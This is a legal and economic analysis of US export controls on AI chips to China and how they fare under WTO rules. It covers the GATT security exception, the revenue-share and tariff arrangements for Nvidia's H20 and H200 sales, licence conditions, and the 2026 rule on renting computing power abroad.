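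A chip built to military specifications might count as an implement of war, according to the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, whose work Jaffe draws on. An Nvidia processor designed for commercial data centres would not, so it can come under heading (ii) only as one of the "other goods", and whether it does depends on the purpose of the trade.

The strongest American argument rests on the word "indirectly". In 1947 the Australian delegate asked about iron ore that would go first to an ordinary smelter and end up with a foreign army. The American delegate answered that the clause would cover the ore if the exporting country was satisfied that the sale was meant to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately". AI chips may fit that description. China's policy of military–civil fusion encourages private companies to supply its armed forces. A civilian cloud company can also run military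 work on its chips without moving them. Jaffe cites a January 2024 report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban.

China answers that the clause concerns the purpose of the trade, not what the goods could do. Armies use trucks, flour and laptops, so if possible military use were enough, a government could stop trade in almost anything. Czechoslovakia made this objection in 1949. The American delegation replied that officials examined each application, and did not claim such a broad power. It gave the example of ball bearings that a buyer said were for farm machinery, but whose size and precision suggested they were for aircraft.

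The term "military establishment" also has limits. In 1947, American law used "National Military Establishment" for the armed services and the boards that served them. The Australian delegate doubted that the term would cover a factory that made war materials only part-time. By the same reasoning, a Chinese internet company with one defence contract is not a military establishment, and the United States would have to show that selling chips to the company was a way of supplying one.

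A panel could apply the clause first to the control list and then to the licences. Putting advanced AI chips on a control list is easy to defend because they have clear military uses. So is refusing a licence when officials have evidence that the buyer works for the military. A presumption of denial for every buyer in China is harder to defend, because it also covers hospitals and game studios. The milder case-by-case review that BIS introduced for some chips in January 2026 may be easier to justify as a security measure, because it is closer to how American officials treated the ball bearings.

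The United States would reply that its officials cannot see what a chip in a Chinese data centre is doing, and that only a rule for the whole category prevents diversion. This argument is serious because the treaty lets each member decide what is "necessary", and a panel that accepted a link between AI chips and the Chinese military might have no basis for demanding a narrower rule.

The rules on evidence also help the United States. Under paragraph (a), it could refuse to disclose what it knows about Chinese buyers, as it refused in 1949 to name the goods it thought most strategic. Panels have relied on public information when governments refused to disclose their own. Russia described its emergency to the panel only as a hypothetical situation and still won. A panel without access to intelligence might accept proof that the chips have military uses in place of proof that they are sold for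 a military purpose.

Heading (ii) would not cover everything BIS wants to prevent. One of BIS's stated aims is to stop China from using chips to monitor its citizens. Unless the armed forces do the monitoring, this aim is unrelated to supplying a military establishment, and the United States would need to rely on heading (iii) or the GATT's separate exceptions for matters such as public morals.

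### Is the rivalry an emergency?

Kim cites several events as evidence of a US–China emergency. In 2022 President Biden said that American forces would defend Taiwan. In 2023 a Chinese spy balloon crossed American territory, President Xi spoke of preparing for war, and senior US Air Force figures predicted a conflict as early as 2025. Kim thinks these events amount at least to "latent armed conflict", one of the situations listed in the Russian case.

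Even so, Kim expects a panel to find no emergency, because the United States and China still trade, negotiate and maintain embassies. It has since become harder to argue that an emergency exists. In late 2025 the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to affiliates in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, and governments close to a breakdown in relations do not usually make such bargains.

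Kim considers whether the exception covers American subsidies for chip factories, where the supposed emergency would be a chip shortage. Export controls are more closely connected to military interests, so they have a somewhat better chance of qualifying. But it is doubtful that they would pass the test in the Hong Kong case, because that panel looked at the state of relations between the countries rather than the seriousness of the threat.

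American officials object to the test itself. In January 2023 they told WTO members that governments "must anticipate – not react to – issues of national security", and that under the panels' reading a country could not act until the damage was irreparable. Maruyama and Wolff add that the rulings reward aggression. They argue that the panel might have excused the Hong Kong label if Washington had declared a state of hostilities with China.

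These are good objections to relying on heading (iii) alone. They are weaker for chips, because heading (ii) already lets countries take preventive action in peacetime against trade that supplies a foreign military, though not against a rival's economy.

### Security or economic lead?

In its WTO complaint, China accuses the United States of using export controls to preserve "its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors", a phrase from the American export control statute of 2018. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a "national security imperative". The panel in the Russian case warned that members may not relabel trade interests as security interests, and China could argue that the United States has done so openly.

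In its defence, the United States can point to a consistent record. Officials cited Chinese military modernisation when they issued every major rule since 2022, rather than later in answer to a lawsuit. Weapons design, code-breaking and autonomous systems all use large amounts of computing power, so a lead in chips is partly a military lead. Mixed motives have not defeated the exception before. The Russian decree on transit listed "economic security" among its aims, and the panel still accepted it.

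Jaffe therefore expects the United States to show a plausible link between the controls and its security fairly easily. China might compare the controls' effect on other countries with the harm Saudi Arabia did to foreign rights holders. But the Saudi measure failed mainly because not acting against pirates did nothing for Saudi security, whereas keeping chips from Chinese buyers clearly can limit what the Chinese military obtains.

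China would do better to challenge individual measures than the policy as a whole. Saudi Arabia won on one measure and lost on another, and a panel could likewise uphold some of the American rules and reject others. The hardest to defend would be those with commercial terms attached, such as the December 2025 agreement to allow H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds, because a payment does not reduce any threat the chip poses to American security.

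Jaffe puts the whole defence's chances of success "somewhere between likely and a close call", which seems right for the controls taken together. The defence is likely to succeed for refusals based on evidence about a particular buyer, but it is a close call for a general policy of denial.

### What would a ruling change?

The United States could block a ruling on chips by appealing it to the Appellate Body, which has no members, as it did with the steel and Hong Kong reports. Losing governments had done this in 15 cases by January 2023, according to Maruyama and Wolff. WTO members have adopted only one security ruling, in the case where Russia invoked the exception and won.

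Governments that object to a security measure have sometimes retaliated before a ruling. The European Union classified the American steel duties as "safeguards", a type of emergency import restriction for which the rules allow a quicker response, and imposed duties of its own. China has restricted exports of minerals to the United States without WTO authorisation.

A ruling could matter more for America's allies. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, and the European Union and Japan, like China, belong to the arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators. If China challenged the Dutch controls, the ruling could therefore be final. The arguments about military supply and emergency would be much the same as in a case against the United States.

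An American victory would also help other governments defend their own restrictions, especially under heading (iii). The panel in the Russian case held that it did not matter which country had caused the emergency. If a panel found that US–China relations were an emergency, China could use the same finding to defend its restrictions on minerals. A victory under heading (ii) would help any government that wanted to stop selling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to a country with a large army.

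### Proposals to repair the exception

Maruyama and Wolff propose that panels stop judging security claims. A government could invoke the exception freely, but any country that lost trade could immediately withdraw concessions of equal value, for example by raising its own tariffs. In one version, a panel would have 60 days to estimate the damage. In another, the two sides would have about 60 days to agree on compensation. If they failed, the injured country could withdraw concessions at once, and a panel would review the withdrawal only if the other side complained that it was excessive.

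The idea resembles Leddy's answer of 1947, and in January 2023 American officials themselves told WTO members to seek this kind of remedy. The remedy comes from a GATT doctrine called non-violation, which lets a member claim compensation for a lawful measure that deprives it of benefits it could expect. Governments have rarely used the doctrine, and the United States never explained how it would work for security measures.

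The proposal fits tariffs better than chip controls. If the United States taxes Swiss steel, the lost trade is easy to estimate and Switzerland can tax something in return. With chips, a panel would have to guess how many Chinese companies would have bought, including companies that never applied for a licence because they expected a refusal. China could then raise its duties on American goods, but it still wouldn't get the chips. Malaysia and Thailand now also face American licence requirements, and raising tariffs on American products might hurt them more than the United States. The proposal's main benefit would be an agreed limit on retaliation that already takes place.

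Maruyama and Wolff also consider letting members opt out of security disputes entirely, but reject the idea because injured countries might then retaliate without limit. A country that opted out could not challenge other members' security claims. If the United States opted out, its chip controls would be protected, but it could not challenge any Chinese mineral restriction that Beijing defended on security grounds.

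A different repair would keep the panels but change their questions. So far they have started with the emergency and, in the American cases, stopped there. They could start instead by asking exactly what a government wants to protect, and then whether the instrument it has chosen suits that aim. The economics of trade policy gives some guidance:

- To increase production at home, a subsidy is better than a tariff, because it does not raise prices for buyers.
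- To reduce dependence on imports, a tariff is better. With simple straight-line supply and demand curves of equal slope, a subsidy has to be twice as large as a tariff to cut imports by the same amount, since it does nothing to reduce purchases.
- To weaken a rival's industry, an export ban on a component it cannot replace may work better than a tariff on its finished products.

Under this method, Washington would have to state the aim of its chip controls. If the aim is to keep processors from the Chinese military, licences based on the buyer's identity fit it well. If the aim is to slow down Chinese AI in general, a ban on the best chips fits better, but the United States would then be admitting much of what China alleges. The method is useful because it requires this disclosure, which is also why Washington would resist it. The government could refuse to answer under paragraph (a), or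 reply that the treaty leaves the choice of instrument to each member.

Any of these changes would need American agreement or at least tolerance, and the US position has not softened. In a paper on WTO reform circulated in December 2025, the United States again treated essential security as a matter for each member alone. Maruyama and Wolff call this a "red line" and doubt that Washington will accept binding dispute settlement until other members respect it. The October 2026 talks on making panel reports final face the same obstacle, because if members adopted that change and left Article XXI as it is, the next ruling on chip controls would bind the United States.

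## Can a government charge for permission to export chips?

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of two slower AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. In August it agreed to license them again if the companies handed over 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the deal as a "beta test" that could spread to other industries.

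Officials told Nvidia that they expected 15 per cent of its revenue from licensed H20 sales, but they had published no rule requiring it by the time of Nvidia's August results, according to a summary by VectorShift. Nvidia had said it would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in one quarter, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that the government would have received $1.1 billion on that amount. Nvidia's November 2025 filing reported only about $50 million in revenue from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library's summary, so the government's share could not have exceeded about $7.5 million.

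On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. This time the government wanted 25 per cent. Because the US Constitution forbids export taxes, it would have to collect the money as an import duty, as heise online's *AI Chips for China* explained. Two measures that took effect on 15 January 2026 made this possible:

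- BIS began case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200 and similar chips, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026).
- Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain chips entering the United States, in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

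The licence rule sets no fee and the proclamation does not mention China. The government gets its share only because the two work together.

### From Taiwan to China through the United States

Nvidia designs the H200 in the United States and a factory in Taiwan makes it. The chip then reaches a Chinese customer in four steps:

1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and would presume denial if Nvidia shipped the same chip straight from Taiwan.
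2. The chip enters the United States, and Nvidia pays the 25 per cent tariff.
3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment and certifies its performance.
4. Nvidia sends the certificate to BIS and ships the chip to China.

Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund called drawback. Trump's proclamation rules this out. Importers can also avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign-trade zone, which counts as outside US customs territory, and re-exporting them from there. The licence rule seems to prevent this by requiring the laboratory to test the chips inside the customs territory.

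Suppose Nvidia sells H200s to a Chinese company for $100 million and US customs values them at that price. The 25 per cent tariff is $25 million, compared with $15 million under the 2025 arrangement. If the chips cost $25 million to produce, in line with Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75 per cent, the tariff cuts the gross profit from $75 million to $50 million. The government would receive less if customs valued the chips below the sale price, for example at the price Nvidia paid the manufacturer.

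Nvidia told investors in its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so Nvidia bore the cost rather than its Chinese buyers.

Sales were slow to start, partly because China held back its own buyers. In July a US official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia's best quarter for these sales was the one to 25 October, when it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from Hopper, the H200's generation. That was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres that quarter. The tariff on those chips would be $600 million at the full sale price. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US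 Approval* (2026).

### Why an export tax was not an option

A WTO member may tax its exports as heavily as it likes unless it has promised otherwise, because the ban on export restrictions in Article XI of the GATT does not cover duties and taxes. The US Constitution, however, forbids any tax on goods exported from any state.

The GATT's allowance for export duties would not have covered the 15 per cent arrangement anyway. The most-favoured-nation rule in Article I applies to charges on exports, and the United States wanted the money only on sales to China. Article VIII also limits export fees, including licensing fees, to roughly the cost of the service provided, and processing a licence application does not cost 15 per cent of a chip's price. Under WTO rules, a government can impose an export duty on all destinations alike, but it cannot sell licences for a share of revenue.

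American courts have read the constitutional ban broadly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* recounts that in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving US ports because it "bears the indicia of a tax", even though Congress had called it a "user fee". The charge was based on the cargo's value, not on how much the exporter used the port. A charge based on a percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. A statute also forbids BIS from charging a fee to consider an export licence, according to Reason (2025).

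The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and the magazine Reason thought the deals might technically survive in court. Consent is a weak defence, because a company that refused would presumably have got no licence. But it makes a lawsuit less likely, because the companies that paid would be the obvious plaintiffs, and they want BIS to keep approving their applications. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the 15 per cent deal was probably unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

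### Is the import tariff an export tax in disguise?

A tariff is due when a chip enters the country, before anyone exports it. The Supreme Court has long allowed general taxes on goods that are later sold abroad, but not taxes that the government imposes because the goods are meant for export.

The chip tariff looks more like the forbidden kind of charge. It exempts chips for large American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and public bodies. The law firm White & Case describes the remaining imports as "not intended for use in the United States" in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

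That description is slightly too broad, because a data centre qualifies for the exemption only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A smaller American cloud company might therefore have to pay. The government could cite such cases to show that the tariff also falls on domestic buyers. The argument would be stronger if many of those buyers had paid.

The tariff also covers remarkably few chips. A chip must fall within one of two bands:

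| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

BIS names these two chips as examples in its licence rule. The tariff does not cover Nvidia's B200, because its TPP of 40,000 is above both bands. A government that mainly wanted to reduce its dependence on foreign processors would be unlikely to tax two older models and leave out the newer ones.

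Under trade law, the tariff is harder to defend than an export duty would be. It applies to three customs categories for computer units and parts, all covered by the Information Technology Agreement. The United States has promised zero duty on these products, so charging 25 per cent breaches Article II of the GATT. The freedom to tax exports is an exception only to Article XI, so it does not excuse this breach. Article V of the GATT also exempts goods in transit from customs duties. The United States would reply that a chip that stops for testing and goes through customs is no longer in transit, but the chip stops only because BIS requires it to.

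Taiwan has a more natural complaint than China under Article II, because the article protects imports into the United States and the chips come from Taiwan. Neither has had much reason to complain, because the tariff cost Nvidia money and Taiwanese factories had enough orders.

This leaves the security exception, but the US case for it is awkward. Trump found that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not help to build up the American technology supply chain. Yet the H200s bound for China enter the United States because BIS requires them to be tested there as a condition of the licence. The United States would have to explain why it requires an import that it also treats as a threat. The US government had not published the Commerce Department report behind the finding when the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent wrote *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals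 Announced*. Trump also justifies the tariff more broadly, as the first step in a plan to encourage chip manufacturing at home. The steel panels of 2022 rejected a similar defence of Section 232 duties.

### Which licence conditions protect security?

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to certify that it meets a long list of conditions. Without that certification, BIS presumes it will deny the application. Most of the conditions concern security, but some mainly protect American customers.

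| Condition | What the exporter must show | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Security |
| End users | No military, weapons or blacklisted user will receive the chips or use them remotely | Security |
| Cloud services | The buyer screens its customers, names remote users linked to China and seven other places, and limits who receives models trained on the chips | Security |
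| Site | The buyer has described its physical security | Security |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory has confirmed, in the United States, that the chip is no faster than declared | Security, though the location also triggers the tariff |
| US supply | The sale will not delay any American order for any of the exporter's advanced chips | Commercial |
| Factory capacity | Production for China will not displace similar or better chips for American users | Commercial |
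| Volume | The computing power sent to China is at most half of that sold to US customers in the same product | Mixed |

The volume cap is based on all US sales since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold American customers 400,000 H200s by the time Nvidia applied, it could export up to 200,000 to China in total. As American buyers move to newer chips, the cap on the H200 stops growing, which limits China's computing power in a way the supply conditions do not.

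BIS defends all of these limits on security grounds, because it wants to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. A panel that gives governments wide discretion might accept this argument for the volume cap. The argument is less convincing for the supply condition, because that condition protects an order from an American advertising company as much as one from the Pentagon.

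BIS may also apply the supply condition loosely. In the same filing that reported small licensed shipments to China, Nvidia said it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints" on its newer systems. The two statements are compatible if the H200s came from existing stock, or if American customers were waiting no longer than the "normal lead times" that the rule allows. But a company with a backlog would struggle to pass a strict test.

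Testing has a clear security purpose, because an exporter could otherwise declare a fast chip as a slow one. It is harder to justify requiring the tests to take place in the United States, since an American company could test the same sample in Taiwan. The government might say that it can supervise a laboratory more easily at home, and that customs officers can check that nobody swaps the chips after the test. Those reasons are plausible and might be enough under the lenient second stage of the panels' legal test, but they would not explain why the government should charge a tariff on chips that enter the country for testing.

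Commercial conditions do not automatically defeat a security defence, since a panel can judge each condition separately. The greater danger for the United States is that they cast doubt on its reasons for refusing a licence. If BIS turned down a Chinese hospital because an American company was waiting for chips, it could not easily claim that it refused in order to keep chips from an army. Bessent also weakened the case for controlling the H20 by arguing, as Fortune reported, that the 15 per cent deal was acceptable because those chips raised no security concerns. If so, there was little reason to require a licence for them.

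### The case for selling and the case against

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the related argument that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

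The H200 deal infuriated opponents in Washington, who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the banking committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits while harming national security and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

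None of these arguments justifies the payment. If Kessler and Huang are right, the sales help the United States even without the payment, and a tariff that Nvidia cannot pass on makes selling less attractive to the company. If Amodei is right, collecting 25 per cent of the price does not make up for the added Chinese capability.

Other critics object mainly to the charge. The Tax Policy Center says the 15 per cent deal is in effect an export tax, and Cato warns of a precedent for presidents to impose taxes without Congress. Another worry is that officials who collect money on each sale will approve too many. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. The article does not show that revenue was the motive. Even the best quarter's revenue,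 at most $600 million, is small for the federal government, and the President had already announced that he wanted the sales to go ahead.

### Should American buyers come first?

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill from Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act that December. A month later, BIS put similar supply conditions into its licence rule. Unless Congress passes such a law, American buyers' priority depends on a regulation that BIS can change without consultation.

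A priority rule counts as an export restriction under Article XI, whether Congress or BIS imposes it. The GATT allows temporary restrictions to relieve critical shortages of essential products, and AI chips might qualify, but the BIS conditions have no end date. Another exception covers products in short supply, but only if all members can get an equitable share. A rule that fills every American order first does not meet that condition. It also resembles the Chinese export quotas that the United States challenged in the rare earths case, complaining that they gave Chinese manufacturers better access to raw materials than their foreign competitors.

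### Chip tariffs in late 2026

The January tariff was meant to be the first of two phases. For the second, the Commerce Secretary recommended much broader duties on semiconductors, with relief for companies that invest in American production. The proclamation allowed 180 days, until mid-July, for negotiations with other governments, after which Trump could take further action if there was no agreement. Trump had also ordered an update on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, but by 27 August the government had published nothing and the exemption still applied (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

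On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad tariff was coming and that companies committed to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called the policy "targeted" and "thoughtful". In late November, the United States proposed separate tariffs on countries it accuses of overproduction. 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews that the proposal left out semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them.

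Much more than the trade with China is at stake. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that some $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff paid. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, but most newer processors would have escaped the tariff anyway because they fall outside its two narrow performance bands. Ending the exemption would therefore change little unless the government also widened the bands. A 25 per cent duty on all those imports would have come to about $35.8 billion in six months. Such a duty would look less like an export tax because it would apply wherever the chips ended up, but it would break the zero-duty promise on far more trade.

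## Is rented computing power covered by trade rules?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS now restricts these rentals by requiring a licence for the chips themselves, depending on who will use them remotely. Because this rule restricts a service by controlling goods, both the GATT and the GATS may apply to it.

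### Why renting stayed open

US export law mainly covers things that move, and a rented chip stays in the data centre. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. Data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

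Chinese companies could also buy chips abroad for a time, even though exporters had needed a licence for such sales since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restated parts of the earlier policy, and when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear which of those parts still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributes the purchases to this announcement and says nobody knows how many chips were sold this way in the following year.

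BIS closed the gap on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 requirement applied to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Genuine data centre operators that already had the chips could keep using and servicing them "until further notice". Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* notes that BIS also reminded companies how to report their own violations, which may mean it plans stricter enforcement. The guidance dealt with chips that Chinese companies acquired, so they could still rent chips owned by others.

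### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the renting of computing power in an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 while the public still had 60 days to comment. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

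"Super intelligence" in these documents means AI. An executive order directs US agencies to use the new term, so the "advanced SI semiconductors" in the rule are the AI chips that BIS already controlled.

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to chips for data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. BIS reviews applications case by case.

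Several details extend the control or limit it:

- **Linked data centres.** Sites that share resources and balance work between them count as one for the threshold.
- **Later tenants.** The EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip does not move. An operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant after delivery therefore needs a licence of its own.
- **Foreign-made equipment.** The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content. That exemption does not apply here.
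- **Recommendation systems.** Online shops and social media companies may use the chips to recommend products or posts, which BIS considers less of a threat.

Operators that already had large Chinese tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to withhold future chips rather than directly forbidding the service, consistent with its long-held view that the service is not an export. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centres with Chinese tenants "significant but contestable".

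A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. BIS also restored the older licence requirements for two wider groups of countries that it had drawn up over national security and missile concerns.

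The rule also covers chip manufacturing. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. It has now removed some ways of rebutting that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country subject to a licence requirement. A Chinese design company therefore gains less by opening an office in Singapore and ordering its chips from there.

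### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The threshold is a sum of the TPP of individual chips, so it takes fewer new chips than old ones to reach it:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | About 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 301 |

Nvidia sells B200-generation processors in racks of 72. Four racks come to 11,520,000 TPP and five to 14,400,000, so a Chinese tenant can rent four without triggering the control. Four racks draw roughly half a megawatt, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts.

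A tenant at the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP has little computing power for training a leading model. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold equals 750,000 trillion operations per second. A training run that achieves 40 per cent of that peak performs just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. BIS's now-abandoned control on model weights started at 10²⁶ operations, which the tenant would need more than ten years to reach.

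BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which is a reason to set the limit so low. The low limit makes evasion more laborious but doesn't prevent it, because a tenant could rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Training one model across their sites would be difficult, but each site could run its own copy of a finished model.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

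Data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026). Parekh argues that the US government largely chose this system for good reasons.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 1,000 B200s for a new site in Johor and rent 400 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. It also needs one because of the tenant, since 400 chips at 40,000 TPP each make 16,000,000. Small changes to the facts alter the result:

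| Change | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant rents only 250 chips | Yes | No, at 10,000,000 TPP |
| The tenant rents 250 chips at each of two linked sites | Yes | Yes, at 20,000,000 TPP |
| An American company owns the data centre | No, subject to reports | Yes |
| The data centre is in Japan | No | Yes |
| The tenant is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
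| The tenant only runs recommendations for an online shop | Yes | No |

If the site had opened with a Japanese tenant and the Chinese developer had replaced that tenant in 2027, the Malaysian operator would have to apply for the licence, and the American supplier might not know about the change.

The exemption for recommendation systems may be the hardest part to enforce, because the same chips can train a chatbot and an operator may not see which programs its tenants run. Operators also have to find out who ultimately owns each tenant. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate and comment on how BIS adds up computing power toward the threshold.

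### Computing power as a service

The GATS applies to government measures "affecting trade in services", and divides that trade into four modes of supply:

1. Cross-border supply: a company in Shanghai uses chips in Malaysia over a network.
2. Consumption abroad: the customer travels to Malaysia and uses the service there.
3. Commercial presence: an American cloud company opens a data centre in Malaysia.
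4. Presence of natural persons: the company sends engineers to Malaysia for a limited time.

Rented compute best fits the first mode. It might also fit the second, because the computing takes place where the chips are and WTO members have never agreed on where the line between the two modes falls for online services. The choice of mode matters because members make separate promises for each one.

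Countries' commitments on services trade are in schedules that mostly date from the 1990s and do not mention cloud computing. Many schedules use a 1991 UN classification that includes "time-sharing services", meaning the purchase of computer time. The term dates from the mainframe era, but it describes renting an AI chip fairly well. In *US – Gambling* (2005), Antigua's challenge to US bans on online betting, the panel held that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet.

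The United States made broad commitments on computer services. China might dispute that rented compute is a computer service, because its own regulator licenses much of the cloud business as telecommunications, a sector China has opened less. However members classify it, their commitments mainly open their own markets to foreign suppliers. The American commitments help a Malaysian cloud company sell to customers in the United States, but they do not give a customer in Malaysia or China a right to buy from an American company.

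Article XVI also concerns imports. It protects foreign suppliers' access to the American market, while the chip rule restricts supply to Chinese customers. In the sectors a member has listed, Article XVI forbids limits such as caps on the number of suppliers or on total output, and the *US – Gambling* reports treated a complete ban as a quota of zero. Although 12,000,000 TPP might look like a cap on output, a footnote excludes measures that "limit inputs for the supply of services" from the rule on output caps, and chips are an input to rented compute.

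### May a country restrict its own service exports?

The economist Rudolf Adlung, formerly of the WTO Secretariat, is one of the few scholars to have studied export policies under the GATS. The agreement has no equivalent of the GATT's general ban on export restrictions. Members can promise not to limit service exports, because Article XVIII lets them add commitments of almost any kind, but they have no general duty to make such a promise.

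That leaves the most-favoured-nation rule in GATS Article II, which applies even in sectors a member has not listed. It requires equal treatment for the "services and service suppliers" of other members, but it doesn't mention their customers. If the United States barred American cloud companies from serving China but let them serve India, both the service and its supplier would be American, so China would struggle to name a Chinese service or supplier that had been treated worse. The GATT's version of the rule is wider because it expressly covers products bound for other countries.

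China could answer that many of the customers also supply services. A Chinese AI developer that rents chips in Malaysia may use them to run a chatbot for paying users in the United States or Europe. US limits on its computing power make that service harder to supply, while a French competitor faces no such limits. WTO tribunals have read "affecting" broadly, so a measure need not regulate a service directly to fall under the GATS. This is China's most promising argument under Article II, though it would not help a Chinese company that uses rented chips only for its own research.

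Malaysia has a simpler case. Its cloud companies are clearly service suppliers, and they need a licence for chips that their Japanese competitors can buy without one. Under Article XVII, Malaysia could also object that American-owned data centres on its territory are exempt. That article requires a member to treat foreign suppliers in listed sectors no worse than its own. Since the American commitments concern supply to the American market, Malaysia would do best to rely on cloud companies with customers in the United States.

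When the supplier is in Malaysia and the customer is in China, both countries would face a further difficulty, because the United States would argue that its obligations cover only its own trade, much as it could for chips made abroad. The GATS defines cross-border supply as going from one member's territory into that of "any other Member", which, read literally, could include trade in which the United States is neither seller nor buyer. No panel appears to have decided the point.

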